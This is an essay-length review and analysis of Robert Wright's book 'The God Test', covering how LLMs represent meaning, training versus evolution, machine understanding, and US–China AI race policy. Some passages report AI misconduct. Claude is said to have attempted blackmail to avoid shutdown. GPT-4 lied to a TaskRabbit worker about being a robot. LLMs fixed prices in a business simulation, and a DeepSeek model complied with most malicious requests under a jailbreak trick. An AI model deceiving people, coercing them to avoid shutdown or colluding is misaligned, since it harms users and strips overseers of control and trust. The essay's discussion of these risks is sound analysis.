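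The example doesn't show how much similarity depends on the choice of numbers. If Wright had scored lethality out of 100 and kept his speed scores, the rattlesnake would be about 30 from the scorpion and 21 from the tiger, making it closer to the tiger instead of the scorpion. Wright chose the numbers for his animals, but training sets them in an LLM, and a single dimension need not match a trait as clear as speed.

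A fixed map gives "ball" only one position, so it can't show which kind of ball John's is. Modern LLMs use a design called the transformer, which combines each word's vector with information from the words before it. By the time the model has processed "charity", its internal numbers can reflect that the ball is a dance.

Hinton had shown something similar on a small scale by 1986. As Wright describes the experiment, Hinton fed a network of ninety units information from family trees and gave it tasks that would be hard unless it picked up on features of the relationships. When he looked at the activity inside, he found that the network had learned to distinguish "niece" and "sister" from "nephew" and "brother", though he hadn't told it about gender. One section of Hinton's paper is titled "Giving the network the freedom to choose representations".

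That title doesn't fit well with Wright's account, in which machines in a sense "discovered" that words have meaning, and nobody told them to use their numbers for this purpose. Finite Ape's *The God Test*, a long blog review by an admirer of Wright's earlier books, objects that researchers had been working towards this result since the 1950s. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that you know a word "by the company it keeps", and the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed representing meaning with vectors. By the early 2000s researchers were training neural networks to learn such vectors from text.

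In the review copy that Finite Ape quotes, Wright also wrote that researchers took a while to work out that the numbers captured meaning. That sentence seems to be missing from the finished book, which suggests that somebody noticed the problem. Finite Ape is right about the history, but accepts that nobody chose the coordinates by hand. That is enough to support Wright's main correction to his younger self, because it means people did not have to put the meanings in.

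Wright and Finite Ape also disagree about vision. Wright points out that networks trained on images develop filters for detecting edges, much like cells in the visual cortex, though nobody programmed them to. Finite Ape replies that engineers had modelled the layout of those networks on the visual system. The resemblance is real, but unlike the eyes of squids and mammals, the networks and the visual cortex didn't arise independently.

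### Is training a kind of evolution?

Wright told Labenz that training an LLM is "at least as much a process of natural selection" as of learning. A child learns the local language quickly because evolution has already supplied a brain that is good at language. An LLM starts without that aptitude, so a few months of training have to produce both the aptitude and the knowledge of English. In the book he describes training as a repeated cycle of prediction and mutation.

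"Mutation" is the wrong word because the training software calculates which way to change each number. Suppose a model had one adjustable number, *w*, and its error were (*w* − 3)². If *w* starts at 1, the error is 4. The software calculates the slope of the error there, 2(*w* − 3) = −4. The minus sign means that raising *w* will reduce the error. The software then raises *w* by a fraction of the slope's size, say a tenth, to 1.4, and the error falls to 2.56. In an LLM, it does this for billions of numbers at once.

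Natural selection has no slope to follow. It would start with copies that differed at random, with *w* at perhaps 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2, and the copy at 1.2 would leave the most descendants. Finite Ape makes the same objection without the numbers, arguing that selection can choose only among variants that already exist, while gradient-based training calculates which direction to move. The review compares Wright's version to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which a giraffe gets a longer neck by stretching for leaves.

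Wright is therefore wrong about the mechanism, because training is directed adjustment. The comparison works better as a description of what training achieves. Labenz said that AI researchers make a related comparison when they ask why models need trillions of words to learn what people learn from far fewer. One answer, he said, is that evolution gave people a head start.

This difference affects how frightening the analogy should be. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, so animals fight to stay alive, but training on text rewards accurate prediction and doesn't favour a model that tries to survive. The claim that AI will resist being switched off therefore needs evidence from the models themselves. *The God Test* offers some in its account of Anthropic's model Claude attempting blackmail to avoid a shutdown, which is mentioned in a Publishers Weekly review that found the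 book "intriguing but unconvincing".

### Understanding and consciousness

Wright argues that LLMs understand language in the functional sense that they represent what words mean and use those representations to do things that require understanding in people. When he wrote up his GPT-4 trial in NonZero Newsletter's *ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy!*, he used "understands" both with and without quotation marks, and said that behaviour was what mattered.

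His best evidence there was a working paper by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford. Kosinski used false-belief tests, which psychologists give to children. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what someone who can't see inside will think it contains. Kosinski reported that a 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of these problems, a November 2022 version 90% and GPT-4 95%. Wright discussed the work with him in *How Human is AI?* (2023), a podcast they recorded that April.

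The researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis suggested that the models might have memorised the answers from articles about such tests, as Stanford Graduate School of Business reported. Kosinski later used 40 specially written problems and gave a model credit for one only if it solved eight versions of it, including some in which the person's belief was true. Under this stricter standard, GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old, and the November 2022 model fell from 90% to 20%. So the early figures that Wright passed on to his readers were too high, especially for the older models, but GPT-4 still did well on a test designed to catch shortcuts.

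Emily Bender, who disagrees with Wright about whether AI is useful, also rejects the idea that chatbots understand. She and her coauthors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). The phrase describes a system that strings words together according to statistical patterns, with no grasp of what they refer to. *The Case Against AI* (Wright, 2026), a podcast episode Wright recorded with Bender and Alex Hanna on January 20, covered stochastic parrots, understanding, whether LLMs are really black boxes and how "neural" neural networks are. Bender also argued that AI would make people's jobs worse rather than take them.

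The parrot objection is a real difficulty for the word map, because closeness on the map comes from how people use words in text. A model could therefore know that tigers go with stripes and speed without any contact with a tiger. Wright replies that many current models also learn from images and sound. He discusses the objection through the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Wright discussed Searle's argument with Rozenshtein, saying that LLMs, particularly those that handle more than text, have "finished it off once and for all".

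That goes too far. Searle could reply that pictures also reach a computer as numbers, so the man in the room would simply get a bigger rulebook. Wright can defend the narrower claim that models do many things that used to be good signs of understanding. That claim is enough for predicting what AI will do to jobs or politics.

He keeps consciousness out of this argument. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he asks whether it is like anything to be an AI, and he thinks no outside observer can check. In the 2023 chat, GPT-4 told him that it had no subjective experience. Wright answered that a conscious AI would say the same if its training texts led it to deny being conscious. That is as good a reason to ignore a chatbot's claim to have feelings as it is to ignore the denial. He suspects that consciousness may come with any intelligence that pursues goals, and he advises people to be nice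 to their AI in case it does.

### What users will select for

Wright ended one of his 2023 newsletter pieces with a story about GPT-4 and TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. Researchers had the model recruit someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle for screening out bots. When the person asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote back that it was not and that it had a vision impairment. When the researchers had it reason out loud, it wrote that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse.

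Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, an adapted book excerpt in Fortune, credits this test to researchers at Microsoft. That is probably a mistake, because his 2023 account calls them only "researchers" and mentions Microsoft in connection with a different paper, on GPT-4's general abilities. Wright inferred that to deceive someone, the model needed some representation of what that person would think if they knew the truth.

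Wright worries less that models will become deceptive on their own than that people will want them to be. Someone who uses an AI to negotiate doesn't want it to admit that they have no other offers. A good friend doesn't tell you the whole truth about how you look every day. A company that tells an agent to raise revenue may not ask how the agent did it. AI developers compete for these customers, so the models that spread will be the ones that flatter, shade the truth and please the right people. This is selection among existing variants, so the comparison with evolution works much better here than for training.

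Wright describes a study in which two LLMs ran competing widget businesses. They were told to maximise revenue and allowed to talk to each other, and they ended up, in effect, fixing prices. He takes this as a sign that AIs can find non-zero-sum arrangements with one another, including ones that are bad for everybody else.

Labenz described a more direct danger, in which training itself would reward deception before customers made any choice. An Anthropic employee had told him that training models in long, competitive simulations where deception often works would probably cause a problem. Labenz expects companies to be under economic pressure to do it.

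It is unclear how serious this is. Finite Ape agrees that user preferences made earlier models sycophantic, but thinks developers get feedback too slowly for much evolution to have happened, since wolves took far longer than a few years to become dogs. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, accepts that the selection pressure is real but doesn't see why it is a bigger danger than the takeover Yudkowsky warns about. It may not be, since Wright's argument explains why companies would sell dishonest AI, and a takeover would require much more than dishonesty.

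McCluskey also disagrees with Wright about polarisation. Wright fears that chatbots built to keep people engaged will tell users that their spouse, or the other country, is in the wrong. McCluskey thinks AI companies have so far had good reasons to make their products calm such quarrels. Researchers could test this by presenting a dispute to the same chatbot from each side and comparing its replies.

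### The title and the noosphere

The title *The God Test* has two main meanings. The first is that AI companies may build a superintelligence with the sort of power people once attributed to gods, and it may or may not treat humans well. The second, which Wright cares about more, is that humanity faces the kind of divine test found in the Bible, where people can be saved if they start behaving better. He thinks countries in constant conflict can't manage a problem as international as AI, so people will have to get better at seeing past their own side's biases. He is agnostic about whether any god is setting the test.

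Wright calls AI a threshold in the history of life because it is the first new kind of intelligence in more than three billion years to rival the human kind. He also links it to Teilhard de Chardin's noosphere, which he had treated in *Nonzero* mainly as a forecast of the internet. Teilhard called the noosphere a "brain of brains", with human minds as its neurons. In 1947 Teilhard marvelled at the speed of electronic computers and expected them to transform research, but he doesn't seem to have imagined, as Wright does, that they might rival human minds. Wright suggests that some neurons in the global brain may be made of silicon, and says people need to decide what relationship they want with them.

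Scialabba (2026), writing in UnHerd, saw the argument of *Nonzero* applied to a new case, but Wright's attitude has changed more than that suggests. McCluskey says that Wright used to be rather dismissive of Teilhard's hopes for a humanity united by love, and that meditation has made him more willing to endorse them. By contrast, Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) describes as premature Teilhard's original prophecy that communications would end national enmities, and calls for "skepticism and resistance" rather than accommodation with AI.

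Alan Rozenshtein asked what the cosmic view adds for someone who already thinks AI could matter as much as fire. Wright answered that it conveys the size of the change and the strength of the forces behind it. It may well do that for some readers. But nobody can work out from the history of cells and chiefdoms how capable next year's models will be, or whether a company can control them, so on those questions Wright has to rely on the same research as everyone else.

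In *Adopt AI or Die?* (The New Republic, August 2026), Jacob Bacharach compares the book's case to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because the stakes are so high. He recalls Denis Diderot's answer that an imam could say the same. High stakes alone don't show which god to bet on. Bacharach leaves open whether LLMs are nascent gods or a very sophisticated trick.

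This is a reasonable objection to relying on superintelligence, since nobody knows whether or when it will arrive or what it will be like. It has less force against the dangers Wright told Rozenshtein he was surest of: many people having to change jobs at about the same time, and upheaval in family life, friendship and national security. These dangers don't require superintelligence, and Wright thinks they are enough reason to want AI to advance more slowly.

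## His case against a US–China AI race

Wright wants the United States and China to stop racing each other to superintelligence and to negotiate rules for advanced AI. He was already making this case in November 2024, after Anthropic and Meta had agreed to supply language models to the US military. In an interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, he objected to the idea that democracies are in an existential struggle with autocracies, and he thought that believing it could make it come true.

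Wright argues that a country about to lose such a race has a reason to attack, and that US chip export controls have made a war over Taiwan more likely. He also argues that fear of China blocks regulation at home, and that no country can protect itself alone from AI-assisted viruses and hacking tools, because they cross borders. There is direct evidence that fear of China holds back regulation and that AI can find unknown security holes. The claims about a pre-emptive attack and Taiwan are strategic reasoning, and an AI-assisted pandemic is still a forecast.

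### Would the country that is behind attack?

Wright takes this step from "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. If AI improves so fast near the threshold of superintelligence that a lead of two or three months becomes overwhelming, the country slightly behind will expect to be at its rival's mercy, and may sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres while it still can. Wright told Rozenshtein that the situation is volatile if the two nuclear-armed governments believe such a short lead would be overwhelming, whether or not they are right.

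Whether a trailing country has reason to attack its rival depends heavily on how likely it thinks the rival is to dominate it soon. Let *q* be that probability, *D* the harm domination would do, and *W* the harm from an attack, including retaliation. If an attack were sure to work, the trailing country would expect less harm from attacking than from waiting whenever *qD* is greater than *W*. With invented values of 100 for *D* and 20 for *W*, that is true once *q* passes 0.2.

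Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the same threat of sabotage could keep the peace. The country in the lead will hold back if it expects a bid for dominance to be sabotaged, much as nuclear powers hold back because a war would destroy both. They call this "mutually assured AI malfunction".

In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, Wright replied that the rules are much less clear than in nuclear deterrence and that each side's actions are easier to misread. In the example, Washington has to guess Beijing's *q*. If it guesses 0.1 and the real figure is 0.4, it will continue, believing it is safe, and Beijing will have a reason to attack. Wright suspects that chip export controls, which all three authors support, already threaten China more than American policymakers realise.

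This is a good objection to relying on threats of sabotage. A different objection to the step as a whole is that the prize may not exist. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that there is any finish line, since competitors can copy each advance, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. If both governments accepted this, *q* and the danger would fall, but the case for racing would also weaken.

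Anthropic also worries about instability, but it wants a bigger American lead. In *2028*, a paper published in May 2026, it argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese labs are close behind, it said, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures. Wright worries about what a country will do as it falls further behind. Both worries could be justified, in which case the most dangerous time is when a narrow lead starts to widen quickly. Anthropic's plan works only if China accepts being a year or two behind and doesn't try to stop the leader.

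### Chip export controls and Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the world's most advanced AI chips. When China could buy them, it had a strong reason not to invade Taiwan, because a war would probably disable TSMC's factories. US export controls have since cut China off from the best chips, apart from smuggled ones, while the United States and its allies still get plenty. Wright concludes that China now has less to lose from a war. If the United States seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, China might even want the factories disabled. In *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* (2025), Wright complained that the American foreign policy establishment hardly discussed this.

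The logic is sound but incomplete. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much chips affect its thinking about Taiwan. The controls apply to advanced AI chips, so in a war China would still lose any other chips it buys there. An invasion would also be a huge military risk whatever happened to the factories. Wright claims only that war has become more likely, and he doesn't give a number.

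Recent events complicate the argument. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported new limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Firms that rent Taiwanese chips abroad also depend on the factories that make them, so by Wright's reasoning the new limits weaken the deterrent further. But if China would rather make its own chips than buy American ones, lifting the controls might not restore the deterrent.

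The best-known defender of the controls is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American performance on some tasks at lower cost. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got the chips, he argued, it could put more of its talent and industry into military uses and take the lead in everything. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would be ahead at least for a while, and might make that lead last because AI can help make better AI. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that everyone should share the benefits to science and medicine.

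Wright thought DeepSeek's success exposed a basic flaw in the chip war. Amodei disagreed. He wrote that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, and that the export controls were meant to stop China from getting millions, which would be far harder to smuggle.

The evidence since then partly supports each of them. Asia Society puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and it narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls. Anthropic attributes the narrowing to loopholes and "distillation", in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It also cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. So China is short of chips, yet its models are close behind. Neither figure measures how close they would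 be without the controls.

None of this answers Wright's point about Taiwan, which is that the better the controls work, the less China would lose if the factories were destroyed. Amodei could accept that and still think a Chinese lead in AI is the greater danger, but he would then have to weigh one risk against the other.

### "But China"

Wright uses the phrase "But China" for the reply that the United States can't regulate AI or slow it down because China would win. He thinks some people in Silicon Valley use this argument simply because it is effective against regulation. He considers Amodei sincere, but told Lichtenberg that the idea of an existential race with China is a "suicidal ideology".

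The argument has had powerful supporters for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired and whose members included many industry insiders. The commission warned about China's progress and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. In September 2026, after agreeing with Xi Jinping to set up an alert system for AI incidents, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That remark, which appears in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is a very clear example of the reasoning Wright criticizes. It doesn't prove that Trump would have added guardrails if China weren't a threat, since companies have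 other reasons to resist them.

Anthropic largely agrees with Wright about how this works. In its May paper, it warned that governments in a close race may avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind. But it concluded that a bigger lead would leave more room for caution.

Labenz put a stronger version of this to Wright in June 2026. Making very powerful AI safe may require help from powerful AI, so a lab with a lead could use it to work on safety at the critical time. According to a summary in NonZero Newsletter, Labenz imagined a buffer of perhaps three to six months in 2028 or 2029. Wright was unconvinced. The plan depends on the leading company slowing down, and it could instead use those months to get further ahead.

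### Threats that cross borders

Wright told Rozenshtein that his biggest reason for wanting a different relationship with China is that many of the problems AI poses are international. A country could regulate its own labs perfectly and still suffer from an engineered virus or a self-copying hacking program released elsewhere, perhaps by a group without government backing.

His best example is Mythos, the Anthropic model announced in April 2026. It had found unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser, and could usually build a tool to exploit them. In *The future arrived this week*, Wright (2026) pointed out that China might have such a model next, and that Americans couldn't be sure it didn't have one already. Solid evidence supports this part of the argument. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than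 they had fixed in all of 2025. The evidence for an AI-assisted pandemic is thinner, and Wright considers one less likely than mass disruption to jobs.

Anthropic's figures on Chinese labs also support Wright's case, although the company uses them to argue for an American lead. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often release models that anyone can download and strip of any safeguards, and an American lead wouldn't take those models out of circulation.

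Many people respond to the same dangers by wanting to race harder. Bessent has said that staying ahead is the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models, and a lead does help defenders find and fix security holes first. After the Mythos announcement, the writer Noah Smith reported that someone had asked him why the US government hadn't already used Mythos to hack China. Wright replied that officials in Beijing were surely wondering the same thing. A government that fears such an attack may mistake ambiguous evidence for proof of one and retaliate.

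Wright thinks it will be harder to check compliance with AI agreements than with nuclear ones. One reason, Scialabba writes in his review of *The God Test*, is that an AI could cause a catastrophe without the large industrial complex that a nuclear bomb requires. This is more persuasive for agreements on using AI than for agreements on training it. If Amodei is right that the most advanced models take millions of chips, inspectors would have something very large to look for. Finding a copy of a finished model on somebody's servers would be much harder.

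### Governance, engagement and cognitive empathy

Wright proposes starting with a serious US–China dialogue about AI. He expects it to lead to more "global governance", a term he prefers to "world government" because he wants power to stay as decentralised as possible, with every country having a say. He calls the concentration of power a dilemma at home as well, since a president with control over AI could abuse that power. A worldwide tyranny would be worse because no rival states would be left to resist it. He wants only as much global governance as the technology makes necessary, and thinks the United States and China could accomplish a lot between themselves.

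Wright admits that existing treaties often lack enforcement and tend to fray. So he also wants what he calls "organic transparency", the knowledge that countries pick up about each other when they trade, do research together and are on good terms. This ordinary contact might reveal a project that inspectors wouldn't have thought to look for. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) offers some support for the idea, citing former American officials who said that safety talks give the US valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. But China may not want to give the US that insight, and a country can hide a project from its trading partners as well as from inspectors.

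In June 2026 Wright's podcast guest was Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who opposes global AI governance. In *The US-China AI Race* (Wright 2026), they also discussed whether a global pause is possible. Rozenshtein, a law professor who now works at Anthropic, made an objection that is hard to answer. He told Wright that even the most extreme China hawks would like to cooperate if they could, just as the nuclear strategists of the early Cold War would have liked to be friends with the Soviet Union. The question is whether any institution can make cooperation possible and stop one side from taking advantage of the other.

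Wright agreed that this is a steep challenge and gave a psychological explanation for it. He believes the biases he described in *The Moral Animal* make a deal with China look more hopeless than it is. On Sinica, a podcast about China, he discussed the limits of comparing rival countries, which can negotiate, to cheetahs and gazelles, which are stuck in an arms race because they can't.

This is why Wright ends his book about AI with cognitive empathy, which he distinguishes from feeling someone's pain or agreeing with them. He gave Rozenshtein the example of Nicholas Burns, a former US ambassador to China, who had criticised Trump for not challenging Xi about China's bullying of its neighbours. Wright agreed that China had been heavy-handed, but thought the Chinese would have laughed at a lecture from the United States, which had recently invaded Venezuela and bombed Iran.

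He then asked which country a Martian would least want to dominate AI. China, he said, had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States had done so on average at least once per president. He was questioning the assumption that China wants to impose its system of government on everyone else, and did not conclude that China should have the power. He thinks Americans rarely examine that assumption and may partly be projecting.

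Anthropic's paper describes mass surveillance in Xinjiang and sales of similar technology to other autocrats. Those are strong reasons to fear what the Chinese government would do with better AI, especially to its own citizens, but they don't show that it wants to impose its system on America. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likewise accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as unquestionable. The Martian's evidence also has a weakness, since a country's conduct while a stronger power was watching is a poor guide to how it would behave if nobody could stop it.

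Wright sees meditation as one way to loosen these biases, and it is the one he has used most. Rozenshtein, who admires *Why Buddhism Is True*, said he wanted this to work but worried that it wouldn't. Cognitive empathy could help negotiators find a deal both sides would accept, but it doesn't show whether the other side is keeping to it. Understanding a rival well also makes it easier to deceive them.

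Scialabba thinks the case for international governance is a "no-brainer" but expects little from governments. He writes that the case for nuclear disarmament was just as obvious sixty years ago, as was the case for cutting greenhouse gas emissions thirty years ago. But he says governments may pay attention this time because so much is at stake.

### Did Anthropic have a plan?

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", a post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. As Scientific American reported, the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. The Wall Street Journal's headline described Anthropic as urging a global pause. Wright proposed a more accurate headline in NonZero Newsletter: "Anthropic says world not ready for AI pause." The company had said a slowdown wasn't yet possible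 because nobody could ensure everyone complied. It promised that its research institute would study what a credible pause would require.

Wright told Lichtenberg in exasperation that Amodei had been predicting this moment for years, yet Anthropic hadn't devoted "like a hundred dollars" to working out how countries could coordinate. He suspected financial incentives were the reason, since the company was about to sell shares to the public. A commentary from China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), also drew attention to the timing. Anthropic declined to comment to Fortune.

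The complaint is about half right. Three weeks before the post, Anthropic had published a detailed plan for dealing with China, which was to get well ahead and hold safety talks from a position of strength. Wright thinks the plan is a bad one. But the company had no way to verify a slowdown, as it admitted. The hundred dollars was a figure of speech, and Wright offered no evidence about what Anthropic had spent.

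Proposals soon followed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society groups in the following months. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a more ambitious report, which proposed a deal among all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

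By the end of that month, leading figures in AI had also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe*, Wright (2026) and Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US discussed whether the letter asked for too little. Coordinating a slowdown had therefore become a much more respectable idea within two months of his complaint. Verifying a slowdown would still require a method that both governments trusted, which was the gap he had complained about.

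### The US–China talks

In June Wright cited the renewed dialogue on AI safety, which the US and China had agreed to at a summit in Beijing in May, as a reason for cautious hope. By September the two governments were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, though Lim and Kok (2026) noted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust and competition were obstacles.

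During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments formally agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". As ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the two sides agreed to limit superintelligence in Wright's sense. Bessent said in November that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

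The alert channel is close to what Wright had asked for after Mythos, since it could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a warning may do little good if nobody knows who has to answer it, and as of November 17 neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

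Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first described the agreement as covering "any" military decisions and then "major" military actions, which would leave out many decisions. The new chip limits came the same week, and Bessent insisted that the competition for AI supremacy wouldn't affect the agreement.

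So the two governments have negotiated while still racing. That counts against the view that talks with China are hopeless, and it shows that some cooperation is possible without the broader change in relations that Wright wants. Wright has never denied this, but he argues that a few separate agreements won't be enough as AI gets more powerful. None of the commitments announced by late November limits how capable a model either country may build. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
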